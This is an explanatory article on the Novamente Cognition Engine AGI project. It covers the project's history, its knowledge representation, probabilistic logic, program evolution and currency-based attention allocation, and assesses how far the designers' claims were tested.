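# The Novamente Cognition Engine: architecture and design claims for human-level AGI

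## What was the Novamente Cognition Engine, and what did its designers claim for it?

The Novamente Cognition Engine (NCE), at first called the Novamente AI Engine, was a software system that Ben Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and their colleagues began building in 2001 to try to reach human-level artificial intelligence. Goertzel had been a professor of mathematics, psychology and computer science before he went into business, and Pennachin was a Brazilian software engineer. They planned to apply techniques that AI researchers already knew, mainly probabilistic logic and the evolution of small programs, to one shared store of knowledge, with an internal economy to ration processor time.

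The designers called their goal artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *The Novamente Artificial Intelligence Engine*, contrasted it with narrow AI, meaning software that performs one task for which people need intelligence, such as chess or medical diagnosis. They defined general intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", and they stressed the plurals. A chess program has only one goal, and a program that cleverly manages a toy world has only one environment. Neither counts, because a general intelligence has to apply what it learns in one setting to others. Goertzel (2001) had described the idea before it had that label. In *Webmind*, in April 2001, he called it "real AI" and complained that the field worked almost entirely on highly specialised problems.

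Goertzel and Pennachin also offered a graded definition, in which a system is fully generally intelligent for complexity N if it can achieve any goal of complexity N in any environment of complexity N. On this account, humans are fully generally intelligent only for small N. People can solve almost any reasonably simple problem, but they are far better at seeing than at proving randomly generated theorems, because the brain has specialised machinery for vision. Goertzel and Pennachin regarded the small-N part as a mathematical problem that known algorithms could solve. They designed Novamente for the hard part, which was getting general methods and many specialised skills to support one another.

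### The psynet model and two earlier systems

The software was based on the psynet model, a theory of mind that Goertzel had developed in a series of books from 1993 onwards. In this theory, a mind is the set of patterns in a physical system, such as a brain or a running computer. A pattern in an object here means a program that is smaller than the object and can quickly compute it, as a short formula can generate an intricate fractal picture. The patterns act on one another under two main forces, spontaneous self-organisation and goal-oriented behaviour. They pass attention to patterns they have been associated with before, and patterns that have helped to achieve goals get more attention and combine or mutate into new ones.

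If all this goes well, large structures should appear. One is the "dual network", a hierarchy of control that lines up with a web of associations. Another is a self, the system's rough image of itself as a whole. Goertzel (2007) thought that attention to such emergent structures set Novamente apart from other AGI projects. A decade earlier, Goertzel (1997), in *From Complexity to Creativity*, had called a self-organising system with the dual-network structure necessary and sufficient for mind. But Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, admitted that he had learned from the model only how not to build a thinking machine and the right general direction to take. The success or failure of any one program would therefore be weak evidence about the model.

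Goertzel first tried to turn the model into a program in 1994, with an experiment called Antimagicians. In his vocabulary for self-organising systems, "magicians" are entities that create new entities by acting on one another, and antimagicians annihilate them. The program had very few built-in structures because he expected the structures of mind to emerge as it ran. They did not, and he decided that the next system needed more initial structure as a seed. In a 2001 essay, he recalled a 1994 prototype, presumably the same program, that did little except make the computer run out of memory. If it was the same program, its failure is poor evidence about what self-organisation could do with more memory.

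Webmind, the next attempt, was far larger. Goertzel and five co-founders started a company around it, and in 1998 he hired Pennachin, then a 21-year-old student in Belo Horizonte who had answered an online job advertisement and offered to work for a month unpaid. Pennachin came to manage a Brazilian office of as many as 60 people, who rewrote the system's core. Webmind was a fairly literal translation of the psynet model into Java, in which every node in the knowledge network was a software agent. A moderately sized installation had millions of them. At the start of 2001 the team had a version with all its modules working together across many machines, but Goertzel estimated that it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of interacting parameters, and because it was so slow, nobody could run enough experiments to find good settings.

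Webmind Inc. ran out of money before the team could make the system fast enough, and it closed on 2 April 2001, after the dot-com crash and the collapse of two funding deals. The system's slowness explains why the engineers gave up the architecture, but only partly why the company closed. Shortly before the closure, one engineer had recoded the most critical parts of the 750,000-line system in about 5,000 lines of C. *Cognitive Bioscience*, a June 2001 description of the team's biology software, shows that this software also used Webmind's core algorithms in a completely different architecture, written mostly in C.

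Novamente followed that course. Instead of millions of agents, a moderately sized installation would have hundreds of processes called MindAgents, which take turns working on a table of passive nodes and links. Goertzel and Pennachin reported that the change made the system a thousand times faster and cut its memory use a hundredfold. These are real gains in efficiency, but they don't show how well the system could think.

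### The published descriptions

Much of the public description of the Novamente Cognition Engine comes from three texts. *Novamente* (Looks, Goertzel and Pennachin, 2004) is an eight-page overview for an October 2004 symposium of the AAAI, the main American society for AI research. Goertzel and Pennachin's much longer chapter in the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* was written around 2004, so its account of the current system was about three years old when the book came out. *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel's paper for a 2006 workshop, describes how the finished system ought to behave.

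At that point nobody had published a thorough technical review of the design. Goertzel gave safety as the main reason, ahead of protecting proprietary code. If the design could produce a human-level intelligence, he argued, someone might use it to make a dangerous one. This reason is consistent with his beliefs about the design, but the lack of a published review left outsiders unable to check the details on which his larger claims rested.

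### The argument for designing the whole first

The case for Novamente's architecture runs roughly as follows.

1. General intelligence needs many different processes, including reasoning, procedure learning, concept formation and the direction of attention.
2. Each known technique, used alone, is too slow on large problems or too brittle outside a narrow domain.
3. Techniques that work on the same knowledge at the same time can make up for one another's weaknesses.
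4. So the designers must work out the behaviour of the whole system before they design its parts in detail.

To show the limits of single techniques, Goertzel and Pennachin reviewed the existing ways of learning procedures. Logical planners worked only in tightly constrained domains, general-purpose neural networks had severe efficiency problems, and reinforcement learning (learning from reward) was hard to tune and to scale. They liked evolutionary programming best, but it could be "very, very slow on large problems". These judgments are empirical and relative to the hardware and methods of the day, so a big enough improvement in one technique would undo this part of the argument without any change to Novamente. A test would be to give a single method a wide range of tasks and see where it fails as they grow.

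The claim about mutual help depends on a distinction between loose and tight integration. In a loosely integrated system, separate programs do their own work and send one another the results, while in a tightly integrated one, many processes act in real time on the same changing store and alter one another's settings. For example, logical inference always faces far more possible steps than it can try. Novamente's inference process picks its material by each item's current importance, which a separate process keeps up to date. Goertzel and Pennachin conceded that tight integration is harder to design, test and tune, but they thought it was the only viable route to AGI.

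Goertzel reported one experiment that suggested the design could work. MOSES, the component that evolves small programs, learned from a simulated world that nearness is roughly transitive: things near the same thing tend to be near each other. An external language parser supplied sentences about which countries are near which, and the logic component combined these with what MOSES had learned to conclude that Pakistan is somewhat near Korea. The system had applied knowledge from one domain to another. But each component seems to have finished its job and handed on a result, which a loosely integrated system could also do, and Goertzel noted that MOSES and the logic component were not yet fully integrated. A proper test would compare tightly and loosely integrated versions on the same tasks and hardware, and would also switch off one process at a time to see how much worse the others perform.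 He reported no such comparison in that paper.

The weakest step in the argument is the last, from the claim that the components help each other to the claim that the whole must be designed first. Goertzel assigned "low success odds" to the rival plan, in which several teams independently build the best component of each kind and someone connects them in a flexible framework. He made an exception to the whole-first requirement for detailed brain emulation, which needs no such design. But processes that need a common store can still be developed separately at first. Goertzel and Pennachin themselves estimated that about two thirds of Novamente came from existing narrow-AI approaches, which they reworked to fit together. So their disagreement with the component builders was about how much reworking the parts need, and how early. One broadly competent system assembled from independent parts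 would refute Goertzel's view, but the failure of such systems would support it only a little, since every other approach to AGI had also failed so far.

### "Completely designed and partially implemented"

Goertzel and Pennachin used that phrase to describe Novamente's state when they wrote the chapter. In the Easter egg paper, Goertzel added that the system rested on a "truly comprehensive theory of cognition", covering both what programmers would write and what should emerge from it. Together, the two descriptions amount to a claim that nothing major was missing.

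Goertzel had made a similar claim before, about Webmind. Looking back on that system as it stood in 2000, he wrote that his team could go through any textbook of cognitive science or human psychology and explain how the design accounted for every aspect of mind in it. But explaining how a design covers each topic is much easier than specifying mechanisms that work. In 2006 he attributed the slow progress on Novamente partly to the many details that the overall design did not fully specify. For attention, for example, the chapter uses a single formula to set each item's importance. About two years later, the design used two internal currencies instead, and the team had only an incomplete prototype of them. "Completely designed" seems to have meant that every function had a place in the plan and a candidate algorithm.

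### The Easter egg hunt

Goertzel's long-term aim was an "artificial scientist" that would take in data from the internet and make discoveries with human colleagues. His boldest hypothesis was that doing science requires no mechanisms, forms of knowledge or parts of the architecture beyond those needed to hunt Easter eggs properly.

In the game, one player hides eggs and the others look for them. In the iterated version, they play many rounds and take turns hiding the eggs, so they benefit from learning one another's habits. The players are characters in AGISim, a simulated 3D world much like a video game. Goertzel imagined how a finished NCE would learn the game. The system records who found which egg where. A search for frequent combinations shows that eggs in drawers are hard to find. MOSES learns that short players are better than tall ones at finding eggs under the couch. The logic component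 generalises this to low places, and then to the rule that players tend to find eggs they can easily see. The system now rates seeing as important and gives it more processor time. From records of what the system has and has not seen, MOSES learns that moving an object may reveal an egg behind it. Finally, the system turns that knowledge into a procedure for finding objects and moving them.

The example illustrates the purpose of tight integration well, but it is entirely imagined, and Goertzel granted that a sceptic might call it "highly technical science fiction". The software that existed at the time was learning to play fetch and tag, and to look for an object in its new hiding place instead of the old one, a test that human infants get wrong. It could do these things "in various cases".

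For the hypothesis about science, Goertzel had in mind a system that hunts eggs in a "robust, adaptive, socially and reflectively aware way", so a specialised egg-finding program would not qualify. If playing like that already takes general intelligence, the hypothesis is close to true by definition. To make it a substantive claim, one would have to define good play beforehand, bring the system up to that standard, and then see whether the designers had to add anything before it could do science.

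Goertzel proposed a nearer-term test based on transfer learning. An NCE that had mastered the egg hunt should learn hide-and-seek much faster than one with the same background except for the hunt, and the advantage should be larger the more similar the two games are. This would show whether the learning was general, but it would provide evidence about tight integration only if a loosely integrated rival system were given the same test.

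### Intelligence through teaching

Goertzel and Pennachin did not expect the finished program to be intelligent when they switched it on. "Software and mathematics alone, no matter how advanced, cannot create an AGI", they wrote. A new Novamente would have the raw materials of thought but would have to learn how to direct them, such as which inferences to try in a conversation and which to try when analysing genes. It would do so, and learn how to learn, by interacting with people, much as a human infant needs company to reach full human intelligence.

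The designers' plans for teaching the system changed over time. In the chapter, the system was to learn mostly by analysing data and answering users' questions, with a simple shared drawing panel as an extra. In *Post-Embodied AI*, Goertzel described a mix of lessons in natural language, ready-made formal knowledge and control of a simple simulated body. In *The Hidden Pattern*, Goertzel (2006) planned a course of lessons adapted from the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development.

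One early lesson was object permanence, the knowledge that a ball behind a chair still exists. The programmers wanted the system to learn this by watching balls with distinctive markings disappear and come back with the markings unchanged. They could have told it directly, because the AGISim server keeps a list of every object. Goertzel reasoned that minds learn hard things by analogy with easy ones, so a system that had worked out object permanence would learn the conservation of mass more easily. That is a reasonable bet, but learning object permanence alone took either a lengthy run of MOSES or some fairly intensive reasoning.

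The reliance on teaching also makes the design hard to refute. An untaught NCE that showed little intelligence would fit its designers' predictions, and a taught one that did badly might have had bad lessons. A complete system that stopped improving under long and varied teaching would have counted against them, but in 2006 the project was nowhere near that point. Goertzel placed its work near the beginning of the list of lessons, at Piaget's infantile stage.

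## How did it store knowledge and combine different kinds of reasoning?

All of Novamente's reasoning processes worked on one store of knowledge, the AtomSpace. Its elements, the Atoms, are nodes and links. A node can stand for an object, a concept, a perception or a small program, and a link relates other Atoms to one another. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, gave some examples about New York:

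- `InheritanceLink New_York megalopolis` means that New York is a megalopolis.
- `AssociativeLink New_York immigration` means only that the two concepts have something to do with each other.
- `ImplicationLink lives_in_New_York is_immigrant` means that a person who lives in New York is, with some probability, an immigrant.

The type of a link determines what the software can do with it. The software can draw conclusions from an InheritanceLink or an ImplicationLink. It can't draw them from an AssociativeLink, but attention spreads along that link, which also helps guide the search for inferences. The direction of a link matters too. Goertzel and Pennachin paraphrased one ImplicationLink as "many immigrants live in New York", but its probability would be the share of New Yorkers who are immigrants, which is much higher than the share of immigrants who live in New York.

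That probability is part of the link's truth value. In its simplest form, a truth value has two numbers, a strength (the probability) and a weight of evidence. If the strength is 0.6, a weight of 1 means that the probability is known for certain to be 0.6, while a weight of 0.2 means that 0.6 is little more than a guess. *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008) computed the weight as N/(N + k), where N is the amount of evidence and k is an adjustable constant. If k is 10, ten observations give a weight of 0.5 and ninety give 0.9. By then the usual truth value was more elaborate. It consisted of an interval and the probability that the estimate will lie inside it after a certain number of further observations.

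Links can join more than two Atoms and can point to other links, which makes the AtomSpace a hypergraph rather than an ordinary graph. Goertzel and Pennachin's example was a sentence about a company bringing a new shipment to New York. One link records that the shipment is new, and a second link attaches a date to the first, because the shipment won't stay new. The system can use a similar structure to record that Joe believes the Earth is flat without treating his belief as true.

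Programs are also Atoms. A SchemaNode contains a small program that does something, and a PredicateNode contains one that evaluates whether something is true. For example, the predicate `lives_in_New_York` is the general predicate `lives_in` with New York filled in. The designers wrote these programs without variables, using combinatory logic, which builds functions only by combining other functions. This avoided the bookkeeping of variables, which they considered one of the most complex parts of logic-based AI. Other links record a program's inputs and outputs when it runs, so the inference process can reason about a procedure that the system can also execute.

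### Maps

A single node for New York holds very little of what a person knows about the city. Goertzel and Pennachin expected most such knowledge to be stored as maps, which are sets of Atoms that tend to become active together. The New York map would include the New York node and many related nodes, some belonging to it more strongly than others. Two maps are related when many links connect their active Atoms. A map should stay active for a while because its Atoms reinforce one another, then fade as the system stops learning anything new from it.

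Nobody programs maps into the system, so one has to find them by searching for sets of Atoms that behave as a unit. One can list the Atoms themselves by printing out the table. Atoms are more precise and reliable, while maps are better suited to some kinds of learning. A MindAgent (one of the processes that work on the Atoms) was to find maps and turn them into new Atoms, so that exact inference could use them. When Goertzel and Pennachin wrote the chapter, this MindAgent was only planned, and their New York map was a drawing of what a map might look like.

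Goertzel wrote in the Easter egg paper that the AtomSpace was neither a neural network nor a semantic network (a graph of labelled concepts). It was not a neural network because Atoms have no activation values and are not meant to model the brain at a low level. It was not a semantic network because an Atom may represent a perception, a procedure or a fragment of a concept, and most Atoms have no English label. The contrast with neural networks fits the 2006 design better than the earlier one, in which an Atom's importance still depended partly on its "activation". Goertzel and Pennachin thought the representation "not all that unusual" by the standards of narrow AI, but they considered it new that very different processes could all work on it at once.

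### MindAgents and Units

On each machine, the table of Atoms has indexes for quick lookup, and the MindAgents run in turn from a circular queue. On a machine with several processors, some MindAgents can run at the same time, unless a fixed table of exclusions prevents it. The MindAgents affect one another by changing the table of Atoms. For instance, a clustering process may create a node for a group of similar concepts, and the inference process can then reason about the group as a whole.

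When the chapter was written, the existing MindAgents handled basic inference, clustering, concept formation, updating importance and evolving predicates. Execution of learned programs was still planned but was working by 2006.

A full system would consist of several Units, each a cluster of machines with its own AtomSpace and MindAgents, devoted to a function such as vision or language. Links can connect machines within a Unit, but Units can only send Atoms to each other. The tight integration that the designers considered essential would therefore exist only inside a Unit. Goertzel thought this would work to the extent that the Units matched distinct areas of mental function. But the more a mind depends on tight integration, the harder it is to divide it into Units. The team couldn't test the arrangement because the software then ran on only one machine.

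### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Novamente's system of uncertain reasoning, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), was called Probabilistic Term Logic in the earlier papers. Goertzel and Pennachin illustrated four of its basic patterns of inference:

- **Deduction:** IBM is a US company, and US companies have employer identification numbers, so IBM has one.
- **Induction:** IBM is a US company, and IBM makes computers, so US companies make computers.
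- **Abduction:** Widgco is a US company selling widgets in Mexico, and Jim is the chief executive of such a company, so Jim is the chief executive of Widgco.
- **Revision:** One newspaper reports that Widgco will probably go bankrupt, and another that it will possibly do so. The system merges the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with more evidence.

Induction and abduction are obviously risky. But deduction is risky too once the premises are only probable. Suppose we know how many As are Bs and how many Bs are Cs, and we want to know how many As are Cs. Write `s_AB` for the proportion of As that are Bs, and `s_B` for the proportion of all things under consideration that are Bs. Goertzel and colleagues derived this formula:

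`s_AC = s_AB s_BC + (1 - s_AB)(s_C - s_B s_BC)/(1 - s_B)`

Suppose `s_AB` = 0.8, `s_BC` = 0.9, `s_B` = 0.2 and `s_C` = 0.3. Then 80% of As are Bs and 90% of Bs are Cs, which contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Cs make up 0.3 of everything, and Cs inside B make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so Cs outside B make up 0.12. Since things outside B make up 0.8 of everything, 15% of them are Cs. Applying that rate to the 20% of As outside B contributes another 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the estimated share of As that are Cs is 0.75.

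The formula assumes that being an A doesn't change the chance of being a C, either among Bs or among things that are not Bs. When this is false, the answer can be badly wrong. For example, penguins are birds and most birds fly, so the formula gives penguins the same chance of flying as any other bird. Goertzel and colleagues described two small cases in which half of A is in B and half of B is in C. In one, every A is a C, and in the other, no A is. If there are only four things in the world, the formula gives 0.5 in both cases. Even in the worked example, the true answer could be anything from 0 to 1 if A is a small enough category.

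They defended the formula as an average over all the arrangements of A, B and C that fit the premises, counting each one equally. That is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but real categories are not random sets. They also offered a second formula for concepts with more regular shapes. The system can correct for known dependencies, but they conceded that unknown ones are "an unavoidable problem". PLN also lowers the weight of evidence to allow for errors in the premises, but this doesn't help when the premises are accurate and the dependency is hidden.

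PLN handles induction and abduction by using Bayes' rule to reverse a link, getting `s_BA` from `s_AB`, and then applying deduction, so neither needs its own formula. This makes induction suitably cautious. Suppose there are 10,000 companies in the world, of which 1,000 are American and 500 make computers. Learning only that IBM is American and makes computers raises the estimated share of US companies that make computers from 5% to about 5.1%.

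A PLN system still has to choose which inferences to make. Goertzel and colleagues called this problem, inference control, by far the most difficult part of building one.

### The disagreement with Pei Wang

PLN began as a joint attempt with the AI researcher Pei Wang to make a probabilistic version of his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). Both systems reason about categories in the tradition of Aristotle's syllogisms and attach a measure of evidence to each conclusion. But NARS does not treat its numbers as probabilities, and it has separate formulas for induction and abduction.

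NARS also rules out circular inference, in which a conclusion helps to support its own premises, because the system can count the same evidence twice. It might infer that New York has many immigrants because it is a big city, then infer that it is a big city because it has many immigrants, and grow more confident each time without learning anything. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote of circular inference that "we embrace it". They expected the truth values to settle into a state in which they were all roughly consistent. They may do so, but consistent beliefs can still be wrong, and the chapter gives no proof or measurement showing that the values settle near the right ones. Goertzel and colleagues later acknowledged some risk that PLN would settle on a local optimum. One could test this by running PLN on problems with known answers, with and without circular inference.

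Wang defined intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. His main and more basic objection to probability theory was that it is inconsistent with this assumption of insufficiency. *The Logic of Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), a chapter of the same book, makes the same objection to classical logic and most other traditional theories. Wang had also argued in 2001 that the standard Bayesian approach has no generally workable way to represent how uncertain a probability is.

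Goertzel and colleagues accepted the point about the Bayesian approach, and their truth values were partly a response to it. Some of their methods for estimating confidence were non-probabilistic and partly inspired by Wang's work. They answered the main objection with a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, who showed that any measure of plausibility that meets a few commonsense conditions must be ordinary probability, though possibly on a different scale. One condition is that a statement becomes less plausible as its negation becomes more plausible. Another is that equivalent bodies of information lead to the same result even when they are taken in by different routes.

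But Cox's conditions require a consistency that no reasoner with limited resources can achieve, which is close to Wang's point. Goertzel and colleagues admitted this, but thought one could show that a "mostly sensible" reasoner must use something similar to probabilities. They left that argument for another paper. Without it, Cox's theorem gives a good reason to treat probability as an ideal, but a weaker one to build a practical system around it. Comparing PLN and NARS on the same problems, with the same computing time, would have been more informative.

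Goertzel had another reason for not building a system around NARS. In *A System-Theoretic Analysis of Focused Cognition* (2006), he wrote that he was very fond of NARS but doubted that uncertain logic alone was enough for learning procedures or recognising patterns in perception. Novamente's main tool for learning procedures was evolution.

### Evolving programs with MOSES

The team first used a modified form of the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm (BOA), an evolutionary method that the computer scientist Martin Pelikan had described in his 2002 doctoral thesis. The basic version searches for a good string of bits:

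1. Generate a population of random strings and score each one.
2. Select the strings with the best scores.
3. Build a probabilistic model of which bits tend to go together in them.
4. Use the model to generate new strings, put them in the population, and repeat.

BOA is designed to learn which combinations of parts make a candidate good and to preserve them. Ordinary evolutionary methods recombine pieces of good candidates mostly at random, which often destroys those combinations.

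Programs are harder to evolve than strings of bits, since a tiny change can ruin a program and many different programs do the same thing. Moshe Looks designed MOSES to deal with this in his 2006 thesis. MOSES simplifies a program into a standard form and works out a set of small changes to it. It then searches for good combinations of these changes, as BOA does. The best resulting programs become starting points for further rounds, and MOSES keeps several lines of search going to avoid getting stuck on one.

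Goertzel and Pennachin expected evolution to work only for small programs, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With twenty elementary functions, there are about 3 million sequences of five steps and about 10 trillion sequences of ten. For larger tasks, the system would learn small programs that call other small programs. They believed that people do much the same and that any practical intelligence has to. This is plausible, but the approach works only if a task divides into parts that the system can learn separately, and something has to find the division. They gave that job to Novamente's other cognitive processes, so the design relies heavily on those processes to make up for the limit on MOSES.

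Inference was meant to help with the search itself. BOA's usual model, built from decision trees, uses only the candidates it has scored. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted PLN to build the model instead, so that it could use anything relevant in the AtomSpace, and to steer effort towards the more promising candidates. If the system already knew that moving furniture tends to reveal hidden things, a search for egg-finding programs could favour those that move furniture. This was only partially implemented when they wrote the chapter. MOSES and PLN were still not fully integrated in 2006, and Goertzel noted that the team had done little work on evolving programs with complex control structures. There was therefore little evidence for this combination, which was possibly the most important in the design.

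### Combining and explaining

By 2006 the design had so many MindAgents that Goertzel looked for a simpler way to describe them. He divided most of the thinking into forward and backward synthesis. In forward synthesis, the system combines a few starting items with each other and with other items, keeps the most promising results, and repeats. Examples include drawing consequences from known facts and blending two concepts into a new one. In backward synthesis, the system starts with some items and searches for simpler ones that could produce them. Examples include looking for premises that would support a conclusion, finding a procedure that would achieve a goal, and working out the grammar of a sentence.

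Goertzel thought the two were most powerful in alternation, which he summarised as "Combine … Explain … Combine … Explain". Forward synthesis produces new ideas, backward synthesis looks for simple explanations of them, and the explanations become material for the next round. He wrote this as

`S(t+1) = B(F(S(t) + I(t)))`

where `S(t)` is part of the system's knowledge at time t, `I(t)` is what comes in from outside, `F` is forward synthesis and `B` is backward synthesis. He conjectured that some structures, including the system's model of itself, would survive round after round because taking them apart and explaining the results would rebuild them. He had not seen this happen in experiments.

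The scheme makes the list of MindAgents easier to understand, but it is so general that almost any search through combinations fits it. The equation also doesn't specify how long to combine before starting to explain. The scheme works better as a way to classify the processes than as an account of how they would cooperate.

### What the team tested

The experiment on nearness was the clearest case of one process using another's results. MOSES worked backward from objects in AGISim to a rule that nearness is transitive. PLN then worked forward from that rule and from sentences, translated by the external parser, that put China near Korea and somewhat near Pakistan. The system concluded that Pakistan is somewhat near Korea.

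Nearness is not strictly transitive. If it were, a long enough chain of neighbours would make every place near every other. A probabilistic rule can allow for this by making each step weaker, but Goertzel did not give the rule's strength or the truth value of the conclusion. The conclusion also isn't very good, since Seoul and Islamabad are nearly 5,000 km apart and both countries are near China largely because China is so big. To show that the system could reliably apply knowledge from the simulated world to other subjects, the team would have needed to test many relations, including some that do not transfer, and count the right and wrong conclusions.

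In AGISim, the system also controlled a humanoid agent that learned simple behaviours. Goertzel, Heljakka and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to play fetch. The system relied mainly on probabilistic inference, but also used statistical pattern mining for perception and ran programs to control the agent. This is evidence that a logic system can learn to act from rewards, which many people would not expect, but it tests MOSES very little.

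The team also worked on tag, naming objects, and Piaget's A-not-B task, in which infants search an object's old hiding place even after watching it being moved to a new one. A program that stores the last place it saw an object would pass the A-not-B task, so success matters only if the system learned to track objects in a way it could use in other situations. Goertzel gave no success rates, trial counts or comparison with a simpler learning program.

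In the work on gene expression, Novamente received real measurements of how active different genes were, some taken at successive points in a cell's cycle, together with background knowledge from biological databases. One pattern it found was that when SIC1, PCL2 and CLN3 all have low or fairly low activity, a high level of SWI5 goes with a rise in both SWI5 and ACE2, but if SWI5 is extremely high, it falls while ACE2 still rises. Another pattern used a category of genes that the system had inferred from several databases.

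Goertzel and Pennachin judged Novamente significantly more effective at finding patterns among genes than statistics, decision trees or straightforward genetic programming. They gave no accuracy figures, no results on data held back from the search, and no count of how many patterns the system had tried. The count matters because a search through thousands of combinations of genes will turn up some striking patterns by chance. They also said standard data mining could not detect relationships of this kind, but a decision tree can represent how one gene's effect depends on the levels of others. The patterns do show the AtomSpace combining data from different sources for a practical purpose. Goertzel and Pennachin described their results so far as closer to data mining than to ambitious AGI.

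## How did it decide what to think about?

An AtomSpace with a million Atoms contains about 500 billion pairs. A MindAgent that tried to draw a conclusion from every pair, at a million pairs a second, would need almost six days for one round, and its conclusions would be new Atoms to pair in the next round. Most pairs, such as a fact about yeast genes and a fact about a couch, would be useless. Memory is also limited, so the system has to choose which Atoms to keep as well as which to work on.

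In the 2007 chapter, Goertzel and Pennachin had the inference MindAgents choose Atoms with probability proportional to their importance, so they would pick an Atom with importance 6 three times as often as one with importance 2. If the importance values were bad, PLN would spend its time on the wrong Atoms, even if its formulas were sound.

### The first formula

The formula for importance combined two older ideas. One was the spread of activation through a neural network. The other was the blackboard system, in which several programs share a workspace and the system judges which of them is likely to be most useful next. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted Novamente to concentrate on a user's task when necessary but also to direct its own attention "without being flighty or obsessive". They described the formula by five criteria:

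1. An Atom's importance decays if nothing else affects it.
2. Its long-term importance is high if it has built up a good record of recent usefulness, and low otherwise.
3. Long-term importance is a floor. The Atom's current importance falls more and more slowly as it gets close to that level.
4. Importance rises when closely related Atoms have recently become more important, and falls when they have become less so.
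5. Above-average recent usefulness slows the decay.

The highly important Atoms at any moment make up the attentional focus, which the designers compared to short-term memory. MindAgents tend to work on these Atoms together and build links between them. Importance spreads along the links, which helps keep the group in focus. If the group produces nothing interesting, its recent usefulness drops and other Atoms take over. The designers called this shifting focus a "moving bubble of attention".

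The fourth criterion creates positive feedback, and nothing in the list limits total importance. A tightly linked group could therefore keep raising its own importance unless decay was fast enough to stop it, but very fast decay would make the system lose track of what it was thinking about.

### An economy of attention

By 2006, the design used a currency instead. Goertzel attributed the general idea to the AI researcher Eric Baum, who had argued for using a currency to allocate attention and to assign credit, which means working out which earlier steps contributed to a success. Goertzel shared Baum's philosophy but did not use his detailed methods.

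Every Atom has an account in each of two currencies. Short-term importance (STI) buys processor time, and long-term importance (LTI) buys a place in memory. The MindAgents have accounts too, and so does the Unit. "Paying" just means that the software subtracts a number from one account and adds it to another. In each cycle, an Atom's accounts change as follows:

`STI(t+1) = STI(t) - rent + fee × uses + rewards`

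`LTI(t+1) = LTI(t) - rent × memory + fee × uses + rewards`

Here `uses` is the number of times MindAgents used the Atom during the cycle, and `memory` is the space the Atom takes up, so a long program has a higher LTI rent than a simple concept. The two currencies have separate rents and fees. STI rent is higher, so an idle Atom runs out of STI much sooner than LTI.

Suppose an Atom has 10 STI, the rent is 2, the fee is 3 per use, and there are no other rewards. MindAgents use the Atom twice in the first cycle and then ignore it. It first goes up to 10 - 2 + (2 × 3) = 14, then loses 2 in every cycle:

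`10 → 14 → 12 → 10 → 8 → 6 → 4`

If the boundary of the attentional focus is 4, the Atom has now dropped out of focus. Rent is no longer deducted from its STI, which stays at 4. Without this exemption, another twelve idle cycles would take it down to -20, and it would then need six cycles with two uses each to get back to the boundary. Goertzel wanted to avoid such negative balances because they would make the system slow to respond to anything new. The Atoms above the boundary also serve as short-term memory, so the design doesn't need a separate one.

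All Atoms receive the same fee. Goertzel reasoned that if good Atoms cost more, MindAgents would sometimes use inferior ones to save money, and reason less well. But a flat fee also pays Atoms for useless work. In the example, an Atom needs only one use per cycle to make a profit, and MindAgents are more likely to choose it as its STI grows. MindAgents pay for their processor time and earn rewards when they contribute to the system's goals, so one that keeps choosing useless Atoms should run short of money. This correction is rather blunt, because it restricts everything the MindAgent does without identifying which Atoms were useless.

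### Forgetting and helping

When the system needs memory, it removes the Atoms with the least long-term importance (LTI), starting with those whose LTI is furthest below zero. Goertzel called this simplistic and suggested that a later version might first remove some of an Atom's links before removing the Atom itself.

Goertzel deliberately provided no way to exchange one currency for the other. An Atom that has been useful for years should stay in memory, but its past usefulness shouldn't get it attention now. For example, the concept of a staircase might be worth keeping permanently but irrelevant to a hunt in a single room. The currencies do affect each other indirectly. An Atom with a lot of STI gets used more and so earns more LTI, while an Atom that runs out of LTI may disappear and can then earn neither. Goertzel also considered a single currency with credit ratings, which he found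 more elegant but not worth the added complexity.

An Atom with little STI can still come back into focus if other Atoms pay it. The system records which MindAgents acted on which Atoms and when, and uses this record to build Hebbian links between Atoms that have been useful together. (The name comes from psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together.) If using Atom A seems to cause the use of Atom B, B gives A some of its currency. For example, if thinking about the couch usually leads to looking under it, the Atom for looking under the couch would pay the Atom for the couch, making the system more likely to think of the couch again. STI payments use only links that cover a short time, while LTI payments can use links of any duration. A cap on payments keeps an Atom from giving away all its currency.

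### Does the money balance?

Goertzel described both currencies as conserved, and he assumed that each Unit would start with a fixed amount of each. One can test this for LTI by adding up the changes in all the accounts. Besides the equation for Atoms, there are two more:

`MindAgent: change = - fees for use - processor fees + rewards received`

`Unit: change = + rents received - rewards paid`

Atoms pay rent to the Unit, MindAgents pay fees to the Atoms they use, and the Unit pays rewards to Atoms and MindAgents. These payments, and those between Atoms, leave the total amount of currency unchanged. Only processor fees reduce it. If MindAgents spend 50 LTI on processor time in a cycle, the total falls by 50, so the supply gradually shrinks.

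This is probably an error in the printed equations, because in the text MindAgents pay the Unit for processor time. Adding that income to the Unit's equation makes the total constant. The text and equations also differ on whether the Unit or the MindAgent pays for the use of an Atom, but currency is conserved either way as long as only one of them pays. The STI equation for MindAgents is cut off after a minus sign, so it can't be checked in the same way, though Goertzel described the STI economy as basically the same.

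Conservation makes Atoms compete, which the earlier formula's five criteria did not. But it limits only the net total. Because LTI can be negative, some Atoms can hold more than that total if others are below zero.

### Paying for goals

The same currency was meant to control what the system does. The Unit funds a few top-level goals, giving more STI to those that matter more and some LTI to each so that the system keeps them in memory. These goals then fund subgoals with promises of currency, which Goertzel called "requests for service". A subgoal can redeem its promise when it needs the currency, and the goal above it can cancel the promise at any time.

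Promises are not conserved, so a goal can promise more than it has. If a goal with 10 units could be achieved in either of two ways, it promises 10 to each. Whichever asks first gets the money, and the other promise lapses. In Goertzel's example, though, playing fetch requires both getting the ball and delivering it. The goal `play_fetch` has 10 units and gives both subgoals a promise with a shared limit:

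`get_ball + deliver_ball ≤ 10`

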